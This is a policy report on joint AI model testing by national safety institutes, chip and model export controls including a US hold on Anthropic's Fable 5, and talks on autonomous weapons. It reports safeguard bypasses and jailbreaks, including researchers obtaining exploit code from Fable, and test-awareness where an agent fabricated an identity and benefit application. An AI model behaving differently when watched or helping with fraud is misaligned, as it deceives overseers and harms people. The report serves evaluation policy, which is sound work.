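The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

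*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint tests, all meant to improve testing methods rather than to decide whether a model was safe.

| Results presented | Models | Subjects | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | 14, for general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards against crime, privacy breaches, copying and jailbreaks; cyberattack skills | 10, for safeguards |
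| July 2025 | Four unnamed models | How agents handle fraud and sensitive information; cyberattack skills | 9, for fraud and sensitive information |

In the first exercise, three institutes published separate scores for the same model. On the maths problems, Singapore's institute initially found 89.9% of answers correct, Britain's 94.8% and the United States' 96.4%. The three shared their code and records and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software picked out the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

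The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving its instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, against 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. No team had made a mistake, but a reader who saw only one score would have judged the model differently depending on which team it came from.

Members agreed on instructions and software before starting the cyber tests in the second exercise. This saved time afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

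The results of the language tests depended partly on whether a person or an automated judge scored the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. In one case, a model mentioned legal concerns and then explained how to run a DNA test on another person's hair. The automated judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

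Agents did worse in the third exercise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the fraud and sensitive-information tests, the better of two models passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%. These scores reflect ability as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task. The automated judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of results, depending on the judge and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

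Britain, the EU and Australia ran the cyber tests in the third exercise. They changed one setting at a time and found that few of the changes mattered. For example, doubling the amount of text an agent could read and write brought almost no extra successes. This may not hold for newer models. NAAIMES cites later British work in which letting agents read and write more text raised success rates on cyber tasks.

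The members did not share the work equally. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The United States did not take part in that exercise.

### Who can test, and on whose terms

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made its voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

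Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a second voluntary route for giving the government early access to frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, officials use a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order allows the government up to 30 days of access, while an earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90, according to TechTarget. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the 30 days come before the model goes to "trusted partners" chosen for early access, so the wait for a public release could be longer. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, which leaves tests for biological or chemical misuse to CAISI's agreements.

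The White House finished the details of its voluntary AI safety tests in August, but an official did not immediately say how the government would measure or report results, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still not published the framework. In October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American allies would have to accept Washington's results without being able to check them.

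The British institute also relies on developers' consent. In November 2024 it published the results of tests that it and its American counterpart had jointly run on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. This was a more useful precedent for sharing results than the network's exercises, because the institutes tested an unreleased frontier model for dangerous abilities.

The EU's AI Act also gives the European Commission legal powers to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it directly or through outside experts, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act does not make developers wait for an official test before releasing a model. The Commission has been building its own skills, and was one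 of the three members that ran the cyber tests in 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, developers voluntarily answer a questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Tanner and colleagues report that the May 2026 update added more data sources and encouraged developers to use the OECD's incident categories. This helps outsiders compare what companies say about their testing, but nobody runs tests to check the answers.

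In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research body, invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation skills and test material. The initiative could come to rival the network, with its own methods and results. The two groups could see how much their results differ by testing the same Chinese open-weight model. Neither would need the other's permission to access it, and they could confirm that their copies were identical by comparing a digital fingerprint of the files.

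### When two scores disagree

Suppose two institutes each write 200 tasks of the same kind and run them on the same model. The model succeeds on 42% of one institute's tasks and 48% of the other's. Each score depends partly on which tasks the institute happened to write. The standard error, which measures this chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p on n tasks, or about 3.5 percentage points for each institute.

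The standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²), about 5 points, and the usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, or 10. The 6-point difference is within this margin, so the scores are not good evidence that the institutes disagree. They do not prove agreement either, because the true difference could be as large as 16 points. Each institute would need about 530 tasks for a 6-point difference to exceed the margin. Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding more, because in the 2025 cyber tests uncertainty stopped falling after about five attempts.

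If both institutes use the same 200 tasks, the calculation changes because the choice of tasks affects both scores equally. Suppose the model solves 15 tasks only at the second institute and 3 only at the first. The gap is still 6 points, but the margin of error is about 4, so the institutes do disagree. The likely cause is how they ran the test, as it was with the maths scores in 2024.

### What has to match before a country accepts a result

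The institutes need to use the same tasks, or tasks they have shown to be equally hard. In the third exercise, the choice of benchmark affected success more than any setting did. The institutes also need to agree on what counts as harm. Canadian reviewers in the second exercise judged Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer tested it.

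Institutes also have to put similar effort into drawing out a model's abilities, especially when the result is reassuring. If an institute gets a model to break into a practice network, others can accept that the model has the ability, whatever instructions the testers used, but if the model fails, the testers may not have tried hard enough. A government can therefore accept a warning on less evidence than it needs to accept a reassuring result.

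The model also has to be the same version. NAAIMES warns that companies hosting the same model may serve it with materially different abilities, for instance because they compressed it to save money. A result for a model without safeguards does not show how often the public version refuses requests, and a result from March may not apply after an update in June.

Finally, each institute must be able to keep test material secure. Leaked tasks can end up in training data, and some contain information that would help an attacker. A country that cannot protect the tasks may have to accept a summary, or let a foreign institute run the test while its own staff watch.

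These conditions suggest accepting results one at a time instead of recognising all of an institute's work. Kenya could reasonably accept a well-documented British finding that a model can break into networks. It should be slower to accept an automated judge's score for the same model's safeguards in Swahili, because those judges did badly in that language.

### How tests mislead

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In the third exercise, an agent created a fake identity and a false application for a US social security number, while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The testers noticed at least seven such cases in English. Recognising a test can raise or lower a model's score, since the model may behave better when it suspects someone is watching, or do something harmful because it thinks nothing is real. NAAIMES adds that a model may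 recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can check for recognition by removing clues, such as obviously artificial tools, and seeing whether the score changes. Institutes should do this before comparing results, because one institute's test may be more realistic than another's.

Secrecy is harder to deal with because foreign governments cannot check a conclusion drawn from the classified American benchmark, but publishing everything would be reckless, since test material can explain how to cause harm. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute recommends stating the purpose and method openly while withholding dangerous datasets and ways to get around safeguards. Institutes could also run their secret tests on a few open-weight models and publish those scores. If two secret tests rank ten models in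 nearly the same order, each government has some reason to trust the other's result for another model.

An agency's task can also shift from safety to national advantage. In February 2026 NIST announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). Five months earlier, CAISI had reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were behind American ones in performance and security, and the Commerce Secretary presented this as proof of American dominance. The findings may well have been right, and anyone could download the models to check. But a Chinese official would have reason to discount CAISI's next report, especially if only CAISI could examine the model.

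The network's new focus on measurement could be a sensible way to keep the United States involved, and better methods also help with safety. But its first guidance document leaves out testing agents, trying to break safeguards, and studying whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks, which are the tests most relevant to serious danger. Members have said that agents will get particular attention next. If an agency publishes unwelcome results about its own country's models, using the same tasks it uses for foreign ones, that is a simple sign that it still works on safety.

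### Evaluators outside government

Most participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised wanted independent evaluators as well as the government institutes. A private laboratory or university does not change its task when a new president takes office, and countries that distrust both the United States and China might accept its results more readily. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that high-stakes AI needs verifiable evidence and should not depend entirely on trust in institutions.

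Evaluators outside government may depend on the companies they test. A developer can withdraw access after a bad report, and testers who expect this may soften their findings. Ownership can also create a conflict of interest. In October 2026 Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks made with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops its own models, had bought 49% of Scale the year before. A buyer comparing Meta's models with a competitor's should know about this stake, although it does not show that the test is biased.

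Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators need the freedom to choose their methods and publish, the means to run and repeat tests, and the ability to continue their work over time. Among the 12 African projects they examined, those that designed their own tests but did not fully control their computers, data or funding were at most partly independent. The two that controlled both their test design and these resources were highly independent. This result follows partly from how the researchers define independence, and 12 cases are few, but it suggests that free computing credits for a single project are not enough for independence.

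Government institutes will probably have to keep running the tests that need classified information. Outside evaluators could run most of the others, with access guaranteed by law and paid for from a common fund, so that developers could neither choose nor dismiss them. The EU's power to appoint outside experts is a step towards this. A country without such a law can still set conditions as a buyer. Kenya's health ministry, for example, could require every contract for a diagnostic model to let it run its own Swahili tests, repeat them after each update and publish the results.

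## Controlling access to chips and models

Kenya's health ministry can put conditions in a contract with a supplier only if the supplier's government allows the sale. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to decide which countries may buy its most powerful AI chips. In June 2026 it used the same powers to take two AI models off the market for 18 days. China has similar control over rare earths.

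### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists the goods it wants to control by their performance. A listed chip needs a licence before it goes to certain countries. This applies even to chips that never enter the United States, because BIS also claims authority over foreign products that depend on American software or machinery, such as chips made by TSMC, which uses both.

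The exporter tells BIS what it is selling, to whom and for what purpose. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the application unless they see a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale on its merits.

The exporter also has to check the buyer against the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations, and look for warning signs, such as an order for 2,000 servers from a month-old trading company. BIS officers may later visit the data centre to see whether the chips are there. People who knowingly break the rules risk heavy fines and up to 20 years in prison. American courts often can't reach foreign buyers, but BIS can cut them off from American suppliers by adding them to the Entity List.

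BIS can also restrict a product without changing its list of goods, by telling one company in a confidential "is informed" letter that the product now needs a licence. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that other departments do not necessarily review these letters as they do licences. This makes the letters fast, but because they are confidential, other companies cannot use them to work out what they may sell.

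### The threshold for chips

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer can't lower the rating by quoting 8-bit performance instead.

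The main threshold for requiring a licence is a total processing performance of 4,800. Smaller chips also need a licence if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, because a buyer could otherwise wire many of them together.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | TPP | Position for sales to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | about 2,400 | Below the threshold, but BIS required a licence by letter in 2025 |
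| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | Licence, case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | Licence, case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | Licence, presumption of denial |

The measure is still in force. BIS's latest rule, from November 2026, covers chips under the same list entry, 3A090, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

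TPP leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a model rather than training it. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but moves data to and from its memory faster. That is one reason BIS restricted the H20 despite the chip's low TPP, and why its 2026 licensing policy has a separate limit on memory speed.

### US policy since 2022

The first rule, in October 2022, applied only to chips that passed the processing-power threshold and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's processing power but slower connections. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS replaced the old criteria with simpler ones, under which the H800 needed a licence (Federal Register, 2023). Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new criteria.

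In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended licensing of advanced chip exports to the whole world. Eighteen close partners would have had easy access, while most other countries would have been limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips by 2027. The rule also covered the trained parameters, or weights, of the most advanced closed models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

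The new administration then changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. It stopped sales of the H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. JD Supra reports that on 8 December Trump announced that China could also buy the H200 and the MI325X, for a 25% fee.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that announcement into a licensing policy in January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000, a threshold just above the MI325X's TPP, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from the shipments. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Sales of a chip to China and Macau may not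 exceed half its sales in the United States.

That last limit is generous, since Nvidia could sell 500,000 H200s to China if it sold a million to American customers. Kessler had told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He defended the H200 sales as a way to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Information later reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people, that he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

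Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent better chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply any data centre, wherever it is, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. DeepSeek's cluster of H800s had 2.7 times that amount. Data centres that work together count as one, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

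The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Sales to American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the seller files the required reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, among other measures. The same document formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, but it restored some of the licensing for these five countries that Trump had rejected for most of the world.

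Two weeks later, on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. The chairman, Tim Scott, said companies were getting round the controls through smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put profit before security. Huang told Scott that, to his regret, he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. It was his first such admission, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

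Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. The inquiry continues. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that the committee had authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### How many chips smugglers move

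Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, but court cases give a minimum. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

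The think tank's range is wide because it depends on assumptions about unreported deals. If the middle figure is right, smugglers brought in 70% as many chips in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025, but if the lowest is right, smuggling made little difference.

Trade figures can mislead about chip smuggling. Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025 but shipped less than 2% there, because many companies pay through Singapore for chips that go somewhere else, often legally. The price of a banned chip in China may be a better guide. If the chip costs little more there than it does abroad, smugglers are probably meeting most of the demand. But licensed sales of similar chips also lower the price, so the test works best for chips like the B200 that Chinese buyers have little hope of getting legally.

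### Weaponized interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why only some states can use supply chains this way, a practice they called weaponized interdependence. Trade, finance and communications run through networks in which a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies that run the hub.

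American chip controls use both effects. Officials can refuse a licence, which is the chokepoint. The January policy also requires applicants to list certain remote users of the chips, including those in China, Russia and Iran, so American officials can see who is using Chinese data centres. A company that hosts a closed model can similarly see what its customers ask.

China does about 90% of the world's rare-earth refining. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The next month, Ford had to stop production at a Chicago factory for a week. In October, China announced a wider rule covering foreign products that contain its rare earths, even if these made up only 0.1% of the value. The rule copied the American claim to authority over foreign-made chips.

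Each side then used its controls to bargain over the other's. In November 2025 China suspended the October rule for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies half-owned by those already on it. BIS has not added anyone to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a count that S&P Global cites, which suggests that the threat from rare earths has restrained Washington. China's earlier controls stayed in place, and after the two presidents met in September 2026, the White House was still working towards "appropriate levels" of shipments, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

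Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, is meant to reduce this dependence. Its signatories include countries with large mineral deposits, such as Chile and Kazakhstan. Tanner and colleagues note that its declaration is not binding. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, for a system that records where chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs. The first trial will be at Panama's ports. The system could make smuggling harder, but it will not add any capacity to refine rare earths, and new refineries take years to build.

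### The 18-day hold on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to selected organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in their software. The American and British governments helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. A person close to Anthropic said Washington had also approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

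Researchers at Amazon then got round the safeguards. They had Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. It required a licence before either model could be made available to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

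Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the concern, and argued that if a narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release a new one.

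Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later raised a stronger objection. It reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. If so, Chinese intelligence could already download anything the hold kept from it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the other models, so outsiders could repeat the comparison. More than 80 security executives and experts had already signed a letter supporting the company.

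The government can reply that nobody knew on 12 June whether a wider bypass would follow, and that officials' only option was to stop the model's use while they found out. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and said that CAISI, the government's testing centre, does such assessments. Without a published assessment, other governments cannot tell whether the decision was sensible caution or a misreading of a minor flaw.

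The legal basis was also uncertain. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in specified countries, while the order covered foreigners everywhere. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export, since the user never receives the model's weights. Officials could argue that it does because of distillation, which means training a new model on many answers from an existing one. An entry for model weights on the export control list would have given them a stronger legal basis, but it was part of the Diffusion Rule, which they had abandoned. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

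On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the option of reimposing the controls. Kessler said developers now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June executive order, which puts pressure on them to provide the early access that is voluntary under the order.

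Allied governments saw the hold as a warning about their own position. The EU secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks but lost the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Gillies and Ma's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify". At the G7 summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed the fact that the US recognised frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He explored a scheme to give "trusted partners" access.

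Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the hold with Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, and foreigners concluded that it applied to them. Kerry expects the hold to strengthen "AI sovereignty", the effort by governments to control the AI they depend on. He counts 46 countries paying for about 135 of these projects, though many must have begun before June.

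Although the ban on foreigners angered allies, the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica on 25 and 26 June, while it was still in force. They seem to have concluded that they needed both more independence from Washington and more cooperation with it. The ban may have harmed safety work more directly, because it applied to foreign AI safety institutes as well as foreign customers. It therefore cut off testers whose findings could have helped settle whether Fable was dangerous.

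### What the evidence shows about the controls

China has about a fifth as much AI supercomputing power as the United States, according to the UN panel's figures. Its chip production is growing from a low base. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. Production figures are hard to interpret because some chips counted as Chinese came from Taiwan. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, TSMC unknowingly made more than two million chip components for Huawei through intermediaries before the end of 2024.

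China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in computing power. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly released closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap is probably wider.

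The gap is smaller than a rough calculation based on computing power would predict. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. If it grows fivefold, a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power should be about a year behind, other things being equal. The measured gap is a quarter to a half of that. Chinese laboratories may be using their chips more efficiently, concentrating them on fewer projects, renting chips abroad or running smuggled ones. They may also be learning from American models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes it as almost certain that laboratories such as DeepSeek narrowed the gap through distillation.

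None of these measures isolates the effect of the controls, because nobody can observe how China would have developed without them. A three-month gap could mean that the controls failed, or that China would otherwise be level or ahead. Low chip output could result from American restrictions on chipmaking machines or from the difficulty of making advanced chips. Rapid growth in output could be a response to the controls, but China set up its main state fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the controls began. The rules have also changed so often that researchers have no long, stable period to study.

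DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. The controls were therefore an obstacle for at least one leading laboratory. They probably limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve more than they limit the quality of their best model, and benchmark scores measure only that quality.

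### Time and leverage against substitution and distrust

Supporters argue that controls provide time by slowing rivals. A laboratory with a secure lead can test a model for longer before releasing it, and a Chinese army with fewer chips can run fewer AI systems. But that time improves safety only if someone uses it for that purpose. If American developers use a six-month lead to train the next model sooner, the controls affect who is ahead but do not improve safety.

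They also argue that controls give Washington something to offer. The truce of November 2025 shows that controls can be exchanged for other controls. But the United States has not publicly asked for a safety commitment in return for chips. When it let China buy the H200, it asked for a quarter of the revenue. Leverage also depends on China believing that the United States would relax the controls if China complied, which is hard to believe when members of Congress want the door to China "slammed shut", in Scott's words.

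Opponents reply that controls make Chinese companies switch to domestic chips sooner. Chinese cloud companies had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker software when they could buy from Nvidia, but the controls give them one. Bessent's remark that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s fits this argument, although Beijing had also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips in 2025, so the buyers may have had little choice. Kessler's defence of the H200 sales rests on the same concern, since customers who keep using American chips remain dependent on them.

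The other objection is that controls destroy the trust that safety talks need. Controls have evidently not stopped the Chinese and US governments from talking. China signed the Bletchley declaration a year after the first chip controls, and in September 2026 it agreed to a channel on AI incidents while the disputes over chips and rare earths continued. But controls may still limit what the talks can achieve, because China has reason to suspect that any inspection of its data centres, or any device that reports a chip's location, would help BIS enforce its rules.

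This evidence supports controls on the most advanced chips more strongly than controls on models. Chips are physical, few companies can make them, and a state that lacks them cannot simply copy them. Withholding a model from allies immediately damages their trust. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the June order "baffling" because the administration was loosening chip controls on China while cutting allies off from models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

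Open-weight models weaken the case for withholding a closed model. If they lag closed models by three months, withholding a closed model for four months protects the world for three at most. Open-weight models also complicate the argument for chip controls. Export rules won't stop a criminal from getting help with one cyberattack, because running a downloaded model for that takes only a few chips. Controls can still limit a state that wants to run a million AI agents at once, since that takes a great many chips even when the model is free.

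The objection about substitution also becomes stronger, as in the Nairobi hospital example, but only while Chinese companies keep publishing their best models. If they stopped, American restrictions on models would last longer, and countries that relied on free Chinese models would face the same problem with Beijing that Carney described with Washington.

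## Limiting military risks from AI

Export controls may weaken a rival's army, but they do not set rules for how either side uses the AI it already has. Military AI poses several dangers that develop in different ways and need different remedies. Weapons that select targets without a human could start a fight that nobody ordered. AI in nuclear warning systems could make a false alarm more convincing. A state that expects a rival's advanced AI to give it a decisive advantage might attack first.

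### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon uses sensors and software to select a target and apply force to it without human intervention. The user switches it on and limits where it operates and what it may hit, but probably does not know who or what it will strike, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports growing use of such weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars.

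Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with armed drone boats. One boat's software mistakes a coastguard vessel for an attacker and fires. The other side's boats detect the shots and fire back within seconds, before any officer has seen a report. Both governments then have to guess whether the other ordered the attack. The side whose software failed cannot easily prove it was an error, because a state that had attacked on purpose would give the same explanation. The error becomes a military crisis if either leader refuses to believe that explanation.

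In 2020 RAND, an American research institute, described a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to this kind of unintended escalation. A single game is not enough to establish how likely that is, but it suggests where rules would help. Requiring human approval of each shot would slow the exchange down, and limiting where the boats may operate would make the first mistake less likely.

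### The Geneva talks up to November 2026

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group's mandate required it to adopt its report by consensus (United Nations, 2025).

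A December 2025 draft by the expert group CCW GGE on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), called on states not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that protects civilians and limits suffering in war. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The number of states that support negotiating on the basis of the group's text rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

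The experts adopted a final version on 4 September 2026. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, their Dutch chair called it "a monumental result", but Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. States had agreed on the text partly because they could interpret it differently. Türkiye, for example, put on record that the words about control set no new legal standard, according to another United Nations transcript.

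The UN General Assembly has pushed the CCW to go further. Its 2025 resolution asked the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on them to "advance to negotiations". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Israel and the United States voted against, although the United States had voted for the first such resolution in November 2023. Overall support has hardly changed since that vote, when 164 states were in favour, a figure the ICRC cites as a sign of momentum.

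These votes do not bind the CCW, where a single objector can block a decision. Before the review conference of November 2026, the Peruvian chair of the relevant committee proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument. States will decide only after that whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

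The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts may now write an instrument instead of only its elements. But the United States and Russia can still block a protocol, and CCW members last agreed on a new one in 2003.

Russia argues that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons, that these weapons can reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war assume that a person weighs each attack. This is their strongest argument, because a commander who does not know what a weapon will hit can hardly judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

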